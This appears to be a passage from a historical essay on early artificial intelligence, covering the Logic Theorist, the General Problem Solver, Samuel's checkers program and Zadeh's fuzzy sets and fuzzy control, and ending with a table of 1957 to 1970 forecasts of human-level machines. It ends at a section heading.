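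Minsky called the program a landmark, but he also wrote that it was no brilliant success by human standards and did not surpass its designers. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried adding a test that picked out problems that looked easier, another that threw out expressions that were probably false, and a simple form of learning that gave priority to theorems that had been useful before. By Minsky's account, none of these refinements made the program much more efficient, alone or together, though some changed which theorems it could prove.

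The logician Hao Wang raised a more damaging objection. He and others had found mechanical procedures that proved the same theorems with far less computing. These procedures were also guaranteed to find a proof of any provable statement in this part of logic, whereas the Logic Theorist might never find one.

Minsky thought Wang had partly missed the point. Wang's program could not use earlier results, so Minsky expected it to slow down badly on harder problems. It also worked so well on these theorems that Wang never had to decide when a program should give up on a line of attack, which nobody can avoid in real mathematics. The project's stated aim supports Minsky. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) presented the program as a case study in how difficult problems can be solved, with proofs in logic only as the material. Still, if a procedure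 as different as Wang's does better on the 38 theorems, proving them is weak evidence that a machine has begun to think like a mathematician.

### Means and ends in the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. For each kind of task, it needed a description of the possible states, a set of operators that change one state into another, and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference. The method itself, means–ends analysis, stayed the same:

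1. Compare the present state with the goal, and stop if they are the same.
2. Pick the largest difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces it.
4. If the present state allows the operator, apply it and go back to step 1.
5. If not, make it a subgoal to reach a state that does allow it, and use the whole procedure on the subgoal.

GPS could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Three discs sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The player has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

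The largest difference is that the large disc is on A instead of C. To remove this difference, the program would apply the operator that moves the large disc to C, but the other two discs are on top of it. The first subgoal is therefore to get both of them onto B. The medium disc has to move to B first, but the small disc is on top of it. The next subgoal is to move the small disc where it blocks neither A nor B, which leaves only C. This move is legal, so the program makes it and works back up through the subgoals.

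| Move | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disc from A to C | It lies on the medium disc |
| 2. Medium disc from A to B | It lies on the large disc |
| 3. Small disc from C to B | It blocks the large disc's place on C |
| 4. Large disc from A to C | This removes the largest difference |
| 5. Small disc from B to A | It lies on the medium disc, which must now go to C |
| 6. Medium disc from B to C | This removes the largest remaining difference |
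| 7. Small disc from A to C | This removes the last difference |

There are 1,086 sequences of seven legal moves from the starting position, and only this one solves the puzzle. The program finds it without trying the others, because every move serves a purpose the program has already worked out.

The same procedure works on logic with a different table. In an example that Minsky takes from Newell, Shaw and Simon, GPS has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first detects that S is on the wrong side of "and", and looks up a rule for swapping sides. It then detects "implies" where the goal has "or", and uses a second rule to turn "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q to match the goal.

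Minsky gave a numerical argument for why subgoals matter. If there are ten possible steps at every point and a solution takes 20 steps, a blind search may need 10²⁰ trials, more than any machine could carry out. If the program first finds four evenly spaced intermediate results, it needs only five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10⁴ (50,000) trials, which a computer of 1960 could manage. Even a planner that failed a million times before it found the right intermediate results would save an enormous amount of work.

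Newell, Shaw and Simon also proposed using GPS on itself, by giving it the problem of finding a good set of differences for a new kind of task. Minsky thought this was perhaps the first specific proposal for how a problem-solving program could improve its own methods. It addressed the main weakness of means–ends analysis. As Minsky pointed out, the method reduces the search only to the extent that its table of differences is specific, and a person had to supply the table until a program could work out its own.

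### A checkers program that learned

Critics of computers often said that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it to. Supporters of symbolic programs usually answered by pointing to a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

Samuel's program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. It cannot follow them all to the end of the game, because a full search of checkers would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices, so it stops after a few moves and scores each position it has reached. The score is a weighted sum of properties such as how freely the pieces can move, how far they have advanced and who controls the centre. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program.

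In an invented example, the program has two possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions worth 6 and −2, and the replies to the second lead to positions worth 4 and 3. The first move could lead to the best position, but a sensible opponent would choose the reply worth −2. The second move guarantees at least 3, so the program chooses it and assigns the present position a value of 3.

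Samuel also used this number for learning. The program compares it with a direct score of the present position, calculated without looking ahead. If the direct score is 1 and looking ahead gives 3, the direct score was too low. Over many moves, the program checks which properties tend to go with direct scores that are too low or too high, and adjusts their weights accordingly. It can therefore learn something at every move, instead of waiting to find out who wins, and it needs no teacher to supply the right answers. In another version, the program recorded positions from past play and looked them up when they occurred again.

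According to Toosi and colleagues, the program soon played at an intermediate level and better than Samuel, and it made a great impression when he demonstrated it on television. Beating its author is a modest standard in a game with serious competitive players, but it was enough to answer the critics because it showed that Samuel did not have to know how to play well to write a program that did.

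The program is an awkward example for the symbolic camp because it adjusts numerical weights in a sum, as the perceptron does, although Samuel chose the properties himself and wrote the look-ahead by hand. Minsky praised the work but was not convinced that learning by small statistical adjustments should be central to AI. He thought that a more intelligent learner should more often learn something definite from a single experience, such as that a hypothesis is false. Samuel argued strongly that machines do not think, because they do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky replied that a programmer may be unable to foresee the results of his instructions, just as a mathematician does not know all the consequences of his axioms.

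Minsky also drew a lesson from an experiment that had gone badly, in which R. M. Friedberg tried to make a machine learn to write programs of 64 instructions. The machine generated programs at random, and whenever one worked, it became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that it makes no sense to reward instructions one by one, because an instruction is useful only as part of a group. Friedberg and his colleagues later had some success when they broke a problem into parts and solved them in order, without rewards. Minsky and Newell both concluded that a learning machine needs goals and subgoals, because these make it possible to credit the right decisions.

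### From three programs to a general intelligence

None of these programs came near human-level machine intelligence, and their makers knew it. Minsky wrote in 1960 that a visitor from another planet looking for the famous mechanical brains would find a few machines proving undistinguished theorems, playing games or telling handwritten letters apart. He still believed that an era was about to begin in which intelligent machines would have a strong influence and quite possibly dominate.

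The argument that such programs could lead to general intelligence depended on three premises: the same few methods work across many tasks, hard intellectual tasks such as chess contain the essence of intelligence, and everything else requires only more memory, speed and programming.

### A few methods for many tasks

The evidence for this premise was good by the standards of the time. Working backwards and setting subgoals had helped with logic, and GPS applied the same procedure to logic and puzzles. Programs for other tasks soon followed. Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester's geometry program measured diagrams to check whether a statement was likely to be true before trying to prove it. Toosi and colleagues also mention James Slagle's program for integration in calculus, Tom Evans's for geometrical analogies in intelligence tests, and Daniel Bobrow's for algebra problems. These tasks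 are all hard for people, and a person who does well at one is usually good at the others.

But Slagle and Bobrow had each written a separate program with its own rules, whereas a student uses one mind for both calculus and algebra. GPS was more general, but someone had to describe each new task to it in terms of states, operators and differences, and this description often contains much of the insight needed to solve the problem. Minsky himself doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough for a general problem solver, and he expected an intelligent machine to need many, arranged in hierarchies.

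Minsky's survey divided the work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. In the mid-1960s Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency went through the same list in *Time Is* and found respectable demonstrations of everything except induction, the ability to form general statements about things beyond one's experience. Minsky's example was a machine that is put into an unfamiliar world and has to discover its laws. The lack of induction was a large gap, because much of science depends on it, as does much of what a child learns about the world.

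### Chess as the key to intelligence

According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book, which Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers had faith in chess because they were convinced that certain great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour. They expected to isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work.

Researchers had a sensible reason for choosing chess. Its rules are exact, so nobody can dispute who has won, but a machine cannot play it by searching every possibility, which would involve some 10¹²⁰ moves. Minsky calculated that even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one computer, the search would take impossibly long. People manage with a tiny fraction of that effort, so they must have some way of seeing which moves are worth considering. Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed a chess program that would choose its moves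 by pursuing goals, much as GPS did. Minsky recommended their scheme to anyone planning serious work on the subject, but noted that extensive experimental results were not yet available.

A machine could become a great chess player through speed alone, although the argument assumes that it would need something like human judgment. Minsky himself wrote in his survey that even a program that scored positions only by counting the pieces would play a devastating game if it could look 20 levels ahead. The largest computers of 1960 could manage about six. If a machine did win through speed, we would learn little from its victories about how people think.

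Campaigne believed that people must build a thinking machine as a matter of self-respect, but he called the prediction of a machine chess champion "fatuous" in a passage that JF Ptak Science Books reproduces. He wrote that a cyclist would win every Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles. He would take it as a sign of progress when chess players changed their rules to keep machines out.

### Memory, speed and programming

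After McCarthy left MIT for Stanford, Minsky wrote in a laboratory progress report that AI was held back only by the amount of qualified effort going into it and by computers too limited for more ambitious experiments. On this view, more people and better computers would be enough, and no fundamental discovery was missing.

Computers were improving quickly, and programming was becoming easier. Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed a language for handling lists of symbols, and McCarthy's LISP automatically kept track of where a program was when it used itself as a subroutine, as a system of goals and subgoals has to do. Minsky also had high hopes for time-sharing, which lets people work directly with a large computer.

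Minsky put more weight on programming than on hardware, and warned in 1960 that better hardware alone could not solve all the field's problems. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, he said that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two years earlier. The machine was the same, so the gain had come from better programs. Minsky was therefore an exception to the account by Toosi and colleagues, who write that people commonly assumed bigger problems would need only faster hardware and more memory.

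Minsky then said he doubted, but still thought it possible, that the 704 "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory, despite its crude way of doing one thing at a time. He therefore did not rule out that the hardware of 1955 was already fast enough. Muehlhauser notes that a smartphone, the Samsung Galaxy S6, is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky was more confident about narrower tasks. He would have bet that the 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person.

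Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, saw a gap in this reasoning. He told the same panel that a computer can in principle imitate any machine, including a brain, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly and completely, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. He was nevertheless optimistic about symbolic programs, and in 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from artificial nerve nets in that time without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

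The main speaker, John Pierce, directed research at Bell Laboratories and admitted that he was no expert on computers. When he described the limits of existing programs, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers and practices of the day. Pierce answered McCarthy point by point and did not change his mind. He called Minsky's wagers nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled.

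## What was claimed for fuzzy sets and fuzzy logic

When Simon, Shannon and Good made their forecasts between 1960 and 1962, researchers already had perceptrons and symbolic programs running on computers, but nobody had yet thought of fuzzy sets. Zadeh, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the mathematics of systems such as circuits and controllers.

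### From July 1964 to June 1965

Zadeh began to doubt the usual mathematics while writing a book on system theory between 1961 and 1963. He felt it was not expressive enough for very complex systems, about which people have only vague and incomplete information. In a 1962 article he wrote of a "mathematics of fuzzy or cloudy quantities", which he had not yet developed.

Lotfi Zadeh had the idea for fuzzy sets in New York in July 1964. *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages and the Linguistic Approach of Meaning* (Seising, 2011) quotes his recollection of the evening. He was in town for a conference and alone in his parents' apartment after a dinner engagement was cancelled, and he started thinking about classes without sharp boundaries. Later that summer he discussed the theory with his friend Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in Santa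 Monica.

Zadeh told this story many years later, but the dated documents are consistent with it. The earliest, RAND's October 1964 memorandum *Abstraction and Pattern Classification*, defines a fuzzy set and applies it to deciding whether a symbol belongs to a given class. Bellman and his colleague Robert Kalaba are listed as co-authors, though Zadeh wrote the text. He set out the theory more fully in a Berkeley laboratory report of 16 November, *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1964). The journal *Information and Control* published a revised version under the same title in June 1965 (Zadeh, 1965). The paper's only reviewer was lukewarm, and Zadeh believed the journal would have rejected it if he had not been on the editorial board.

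No forecast of the early 1960s can therefore have rested on fuzzy sets.

### When fuzzy logic got its name

Fuzzy logic came later still. The 1965 article discusses logic only in a short comment and a footnote, where Zadeh points out that reading grades of membership as truth values gives a logic with a continuum of truth values between true and false. His doctoral student Joseph Goguen developed this idea in a 1969 paper and called it "the logic of inexact concepts".

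Seising credits the linguist George Lakoff with inventing the term "fuzzy logic". Lakoff discussed the idea with Zadeh at Stanford in 1971 or 1972 and published his own paper on it in 1973. But the term was already in print by 1972, when R. C. T. Lee published "Fuzzy Logic and the Resolution Principle" in a computing journal.

Later writers often use "fuzzy logic" for everything that Zadeh started. Watkins, in *The Applications of Fuzzy Logic in Japan*, writes that Zadeh developed fuzzy logic in 1964, and Negoita (2011), in *Remembering the Beginnings*, writes that he introduced it in the 1960s. This shorthand makes fuzzy logic seem several years older than it is.

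### Grades of membership

Zadeh began by observing that most everyday classes have no exact criterion of membership. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks are clearly not, but he thought starfish and bacteria were ambiguous cases. Zoologists do classify starfish as animals. He believed that people constantly rely on such classes to recognise patterns, communicate and form abstractions.

Zadeh called the degree to which an object *x* belongs to a fuzzy set its *grade of membership*, *f*(*x*). In one of his examples, the class of numbers much greater than 1, he gave 5 a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He called such a description precise, albeit subjective. Each number has a definite grade, but another person might have given 10 a grade of 0.3.

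Zadeh also defined union, intersection and complement for fuzzy sets. An element's grade in the union of two sets is the larger of its two grades, its grade in their intersection is the smaller, and its grade in the complement of a set is one minus its grade in that set. For example, a man who is tall to degree 0.4 and strong to degree 0.7 is "tall and strong" to degree 0.4 and "tall or strong" to degree 0.7.

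| Description | Rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Not tall | 1 − 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tall or strong | Larger of 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tall and strong | Smaller of 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Tall and not tall | Smaller of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 |

Zadeh explained the rules with sieves whose mesh size equals the grade. If one sieve lies below another, a grain must fit through the finer mesh to pass both, so the smaller grade sets the limit. If the sieves are side by side, the grain only has to fit through the coarser one.

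Many laws of ordinary sets remain true under these rules. For example, "not (tall or strong)" has the same grade as "not tall and not strong". But the rules break the basic law that nothing can be both inside and outside a set. As the last row of the table shows, a man of middling height is "tall and not tall" to degree 0.4. Zadeh accepted this because he thought that the notion of "belonging" did not have the same role in fuzzy sets as in ordinary ones. Anyone who wanted a plain answer could choose two cut-offs, count grades above the higher one as "yes" and grades below the lower one as "no", and leave the rest undecided.

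### Telling an O from a D

In a paper for a symposium in Brooklyn in April 1965, Zadeh applied the theory to handwritten letters. Somebody first collects sample letters and grades each one's membership in two fuzzy sets, O and D. A round, closed letter might get 0.9 in O and 0.1 in D, and a letter with one slightly flattened side might get 0.6 and 0.5. The next step, which Zadeh called abstraction, is to estimate a rule for grading any letter from these samples. One can then grade a new letter in both sets and classify it, provided that the sets do not overlap.

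The hard part of this procedure is the abstraction. Infinitely many rules fit a few graded samples, and the chosen rule must also work for letters nobody has graded. Zadeh admitted in the RAND memorandum that one has to rely on a heuristic rule here, and that only experiments can show whether its estimates are good. Fuzzy sets could describe the result of learning, including the doubtful cases, but unlike the perceptron, they did not come with a learning procedure.

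### Separating classes that overlap

Zadeh proved a theorem about overlapping classes that bears directly on the perceptron. It applies to *convex* fuzzy sets, in which any point between two others has a grade of membership at least as high as the lower of their two grades. On a graph, the grade may rise to a peak and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise again.

In a simple example, two classes of points on a line, *A* and *B*, have their centres at 0 and 4. A point's grade of membership in each class is 1 at the centre and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 3. The grade in *A* is therefore 1 − |*x*|/3 for points between −3 and 3, and the grade in *B* is 1 − |*x* − 4|/3 for points between 1 and 7. Points between 1 and 3 belong partly to both classes, so no boundary can put all of *A* on one side and all of *B* on the other.

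Zadeh defined a boundary's *degree of separation* as one minus the larger of two numbers: the highest grade that *A* has on *B*'s side and the highest grade that *B* has on *A*'s side.

| Boundary at | Highest grade of *A* on *B*'s side | Highest grade of *B* on *A*'s side | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

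The best boundary is at 2, where the two graphs cross at a height of 1/3. Zadeh's theorem says that this is no accident. If *M* is the highest grade in the intersection of two convex fuzzy sets (which must also be *bounded*, a condition that stops their grades from staying high indefinitely far out), the best degree of separation that a straight or flat boundary can achieve is

*D* = 1 − *M*

Here *M* is 1/3, so *D* is 2/3. If the classes did not overlap, *M* would be 0 and *D* would be 1, which is the perfect separation that a perceptron is trained to achieve. In the laboratory report of November 1964, Zadeh required *M* to be smaller than the highest grade in either set, but he removed this restriction before the article appeared.

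The perceptron convergence theorem applies only to classes that a flat boundary can separate without error. If points between 1 and 3 keep appearing, sometimes labelled *A* and sometimes *B*, a perceptron will go on correcting its weights forever. Zadeh's theorem still applies in this case and measures how well the best boundary separates the classes. This was an advantage, since handwritten letters do overlap. But Zadeh's theorem assumes that the grades are known, so it does not help a machine that has only examples to learn from.

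Zadeh's student Chin-Liang Chang worked on this gap in his December 1967 dissertation, "Fuzzy Sets and Pattern Recognition". He extended the perceptron convergence theorem to fuzzy sets by giving a procedure for finding a separating boundary and proving that, under a certain condition, it finishes in a finite number of steps. William Wee had submitted a dissertation at Purdue University in August 1967 that also applied fuzzy sets to learning and pattern classification. According to Seising, the learning part of the machine in Wee's design receives its corrections from an "unreliable 'teacher'". Fuzzy sets and perceptrons therefore shared a history in the 1960s as two approaches to the problem of sorting patterns.

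### An admissions officer for 1965

Zadeh made a prediction about thinking machines long before he thought of fuzzy sets. In January 1950, while teaching at Columbia University, he published "Thinking Machines: A New Field in Electrical Engineering" in a student journal. Seising describes the article in detail.

In it, Zadeh imagined Columbia in 1965. The university has closed its admissions office and installed an "Electronic Admissions Director". Secretaries turn each application into a series of numbers, such as the applicant's IQ. The machine calculates how likely the applicant is to succeed, then follows instructions such as "accept if the probability of earning a degree is greater than 60%" and "reject if the probability of failing the first year is greater than 20%". Zadeh thought such machines could be common in 10 or 20 years.

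This forecast gives a date, but it does not predict human-level machine intelligence. Zadeh counted as a thinking machine any device that reaches a decision by evaluating and selecting, and he thought that two computers of the time, UNIVAC and BINAC, already qualified. The article does not anticipate fuzzy sets either. Zadeh named symbolic logic as the most important branch of mathematics for designing such machines. The admissions director accepts an applicant at 61% but not one at 59%, which is the kind of sharp boundary Zadeh later found unnatural. Its two instructions can also contradict each other, because someone with a 70% chance of a degree and a 25% chance of failing the first year meets the conditions for both acceptance and rejection.

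### What Zadeh expected of fuzzy sets in the 1960s

Zadeh's early claims for fuzzy sets were cautious. In the 1965 article he made a preliminary exploration of a concept that "may be of use" with imprecise classes. He suggested that it might apply more widely than ordinary sets, especially in pattern classification and information processing, but did not mention thinking machines.

Zadeh became more ambitious towards the end of the 1960s. In 1968 he proposed *fuzzy algorithms*, which are lists of instructions that contain fuzzy terms, such as "if *x* is large, increase *y* by several units". He pointed out that people follow such instructions when they cook from a recipe or park a car. In a 1969 report he listed problems that fuzzy sets might help future computers solve, including machine translation, traffic control and chess. In chess, where a full search is infeasible, he thought that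 good strategies form a fuzzy set, as tall men do.

The closest thing to a forecast is in a typescript by Zadeh, which Seising found in Zadeh's office and dates to about 1969. It may never have been published. Zadeh argued that as computers were given more complex tasks, engineers would probably have to design them to process information in fuzzy form, "perhaps within the next decade". He wrote that this ability distinguishes human intelligence from machine intelligence, and that without it nobody could build a computer that summarises text or translates well.

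In this passage, 1980 refers to when new computers would be needed. Zadeh did not predict that they would exist by then or that they would match the human mind. He was just as careful at a conference in Bordeaux in 1970, where he wrote that significant advances in AI might well have to wait for machines that can reason in fuzzy and non-quantitative terms. If he was right, the researchers who expected existing kinds of computer to produce human-level intelligence soon were too optimistic.

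Zadeh's reasoning was plausible. People cope with sloppy handwriting and vague requests, and they rarely need an exact answer, whereas a computer of 1970 needed exact data and exact instructions. He concluded that tolerance for imprecision is a strength of the human brain and that machines lacked it. But he went too far in thinking that computers would need a new design for this. Programs now summarise and translate text well on ordinary digital hardware. These programs do work internally with graded quantities, but their makers arrived at them by training neural networks, not by applying fuzzy set theory.

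Seising, who searched Zadeh's private papers as well as his publications, mentions no forecast that fuzzy methods would produce human-level machine intelligence in his history of the years from 1950 to 1975. Someone other than Zadeh may have made one in the 1960s, but none has been found.

### Control by rules of thumb

Zadeh's 1973 paper "Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems and Decision Processes" showed how to draw vague conclusions from vague data and vague rules. He argued that as a system becomes more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both precise and significant. He had in mind economies, legal systems and other systems that depend on human judgment, but fuzzy logic had its first success with a steam engine.

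Ebrahim Mamdani, an electrical engineer in London, read the paper soon after it came out and saw that the method could also control machinery. Operators of industrial plants already worked with rules full of words such as "much" and "little". Mamdani suggested that his doctoral student Sedrak Assilian write a fuzzy algorithm for a small model steam engine. The two designed the algorithm in a few days. It adjusted the heat and the throttle to control the engine's pressure and speed, and Assilian described it in his 1974 thesis.

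A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how such a controller can work. Suppose it has two rules:

- If the pressure is high and rising fast, reduce the heat a lot (by 10 units).
- If the pressure is high and steady, reduce the heat a little (by 3 units).

At some moment, the pressure is high to degree 0.7, rising fast to degree 0.4 and steady to degree 0.6. "And" takes the smaller grade, so the first rule applies to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 0.6. A simple way to combine the rules is to average their reductions, weighted by these grades, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 units. As the pressure changes, the grades change gradually and so does the heat. A controller with a sharp boundary between "rising fast" and "steady" would jump from 3 units to 10.

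An engineer can build a controller like this without a mathematical model of the engine, as long as someone can put the operator's experience into words. Like the symbolic programs, it only applies rules that people have written. It does not learn from experience, and its rules cover only the engine.

Fuzzy control became popular in Japan in the 1980s and then spread to the West. Companies used it in industrial plants, camcorders that steady a shaky picture and one-button microwave ovens. The engineer Adnan Shaout, who has worked on fuzzy logic since its first heyday in the mid-1980s, says in the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The enduring wisdom of fuzzy logic* that it first became popular through consumer electronics.

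In a 1994 interview, Zadeh said he had expected economists, psychologists, linguists and other social scientists to take up his theory, and that it was something of a mystery to him why so few had. His main expectation of the 1960s therefore failed too, although the theory succeeded elsewhere.

The products also led Zadeh to talk more freely about intelligence. He described 1990 as a turning point for products with a high "MIQ", or machine intelligence quotient, and gave much of the credit to fuzzy logic. The term applied to products such as camcorders, and a high MIQ did not imply human-level intelligence. Zadeh had published an article called "Making Computers Think Like People" in 1984, and in 2001 he proposed a new direction for AI, in which machines would compute with perceptions of distance, time and other quantities. He argued that progress had been slow wherever such a method was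 needed. Seising reports no target date for either programme.

### How the stories may have merged

Nobody seems to have documented how fuzzy logic entered accounts of early-1960s optimism, so any explanation is conjecture. Loose use of the name probably contributed. A reader who learns that Zadeh developed "fuzzy logic" in 1964, and that researchers were predicting thinking machines in the 1960s, may connect the two. The title of Zadeh's 1950 article could mislead readers in the same way.

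The timing of the later booms may have mattered more. Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, just as fuzzy products were spreading, and manufacturers soon combined the two in "neurofuzzy" appliances. People who first heard of both in those years, as alternatives to conventional AI, might well have assumed that they had also begun together.

### Objections to fuzzy logic

In 1980 Zadeh listed the main complaints against his theory. Some critics alleged that it was subjective probability in disguise. Others objected that nobody had given an operational definition of a grade of membership, that is, a procedure for measuring it. Some doubted that it led to better solutions than conventional methods.

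Zadeh had already answered the complaint about probability in his 1965 article, where he wrote that fuzzy sets are "completely nonstatistical in nature" because they deal with classes that lack a sharp criterion, not with random events. A man whose height is known exactly may still be a borderline case of a tall man. Fuzzy grades also combine differently from probabilities. If the grades 0.4 for "tall" and 0.7 for "strong" were probabilities, the probability of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how height and strength are related, but Zadeh's rule always gives 0.4.

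This is a good reply, but it makes the lack of an operational definition harder to excuse. The obvious way to measure a grade is to ask 100 people whether the man is tall. If 40 say yes, his grade is 0.4. But hardly any of them will say that he is both tall and not tall, whereas Zadeh's rule takes the smaller of 0.4 and 0.6 and gives that description a grade of 0.4. Grades that come from a poll behave like probabilities and break his rules. If the grades do not come from a poll, he needs to explain what 0.4 means and why taking the smaller number is right, and calling the grades subjective does not explain either.

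A controller can do without such an account because its designer can adjust the grades until the engine runs smoothly. For the same reason, a smooth-running engine does not show that the theory is correct or that it beats conventional methods. Showing that it beats them would take a comparison with a well-designed conventional controller on the same job. Zadeh answered in 1980 that the theory offers, above all, a more expressive mathematical language and a more flexible logic for imprecise relations. This may be a good reason to use it, but it does not answer the complaint about results. Lakoff came to doubt the claim about language too, and told Seising in 2002 that fuzzy logic "doesn't work for real natural languages".

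## How soon human-level machines were expected

Several leading researchers predicted in print that human-level machines would arrive within about a generation. There is much less evidence that most of their colleagues agreed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no opinion on how soon such machines would come. Only five of the 65 published forecasts in a collection he examined were made by the first AI scientists before 1971. He thinks sceptics may have had less motive than optimists to write about timing.

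Some people at the time already saw the optimists as one group within the field. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported that researchers disagreed bitterly about what they had achieved and what they expected to achieve. He discussed Simon, Newell and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists".

The table lists the main forecasts. Most of the wording comes from Muehlhauser's review, and the years given for "within a generation" are based on a generation of 20 to 30 years.

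| Speaker | Year | What would happen | By when | Conditions or doubts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer becomes chess champion, proves an important theorem and writes admired music; psychology takes the form of programs | 1967 | Chess only if the rules allow it | Chess and the theorem missed; the other two are arguable |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | If it happens within 100 years | Missed |
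| Air Force study group, reported by Licklider | 1960 | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | 1980 | Not before this date | Safe as an earliest date |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | People keep some jobs for economic reasons | Missed |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
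| Shannon | 1961 | Something close to a science-fiction robot | 1971–1976 | None | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines bring explosive progress in science | 1978 | Machine intelligence may have a ceiling | Missed |
| McCarthy, according to Moravec | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | A goal, known only from a book of 1988 | Missed |
| Minsky, in *Fortune* | 1964 | Computers are smarter than people in many ways | 1994 | Very able people must work very long hours | Too vague to judge |
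| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" | 1987–1997 | None | Missed |
| Minsky, in *Life* | 1970 | A machine of average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Minsky denied saying it | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | None | Missed |

### Simon's ten years

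Simon gave his talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and he and Newell published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years. Simon expected that a computer would become chess champion, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

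Machines could do all this without coming near human-level intelligence. Simon also made a broader claim, with no date, that machines would match the mind's range of problems "in a visible future". The rest of the talk helps to explain this claim. His listeners used mathematics on well-structured problems, such as scheduling production, but he told them that most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon thought that heuristic programs opened such problems to computers for the first time. He ended the talk with the hope "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019).

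Simon was therefore probably talking about the kinds of problem a computer could work on, and a machine that worked on all of them rather badly might fit what he said. The claim was still extremely bold for 1957, and he warned the audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician with whom Zadeh later discussed fuzzy sets, objected at once, writing to the journal in March 1958. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for forecasters, which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

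With three years left, Simon told *Fortune* that he stood by the forecasts. No computer was champion in 1967, and none beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In an exchange of emails, Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed the source of the chess prediction. Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Chess took 40 years instead of ten, so he may have been thinking of the direction of research rather than the dates.

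### Simon's twenty years

Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Later writers often date the prediction to 1965, which would move its deadline from 1980 to 1985.

Muehlhauser points out that people usually quote Simon's sentence without what follows it, where Simon says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. His examples were some kinds of problem solving, services that depend on meeting people face to face, and work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence.

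This inference is weak, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or move 10 loads on a building site, and a person can process 10 invoices or move 5 loads. The machine is better at both, but in the time each takes to move one load, the machine could process 10 invoices and the person only 2. If there are not enough machines for everything, they should process the invoices and people should move the loads.

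Simon himself distinguished technical feasibility from economics, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". A RAND paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had similarly argued that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economics.

Simon was thus committed to the view that by 1980, for any job, someone could build a machine able to do it. His view did not require that one machine could do every job, that the machines would be cheap enough to buy, or that they would cause mass unemployment. He expected people to spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it. This is milder than the famous sentence suggests on its own, but the sentence's technological claim is as strong as it looks, and it was wrong. In 1980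 people were still doing most of the jobs he had expected them to give up.

### Minsky from 1961 to 1967

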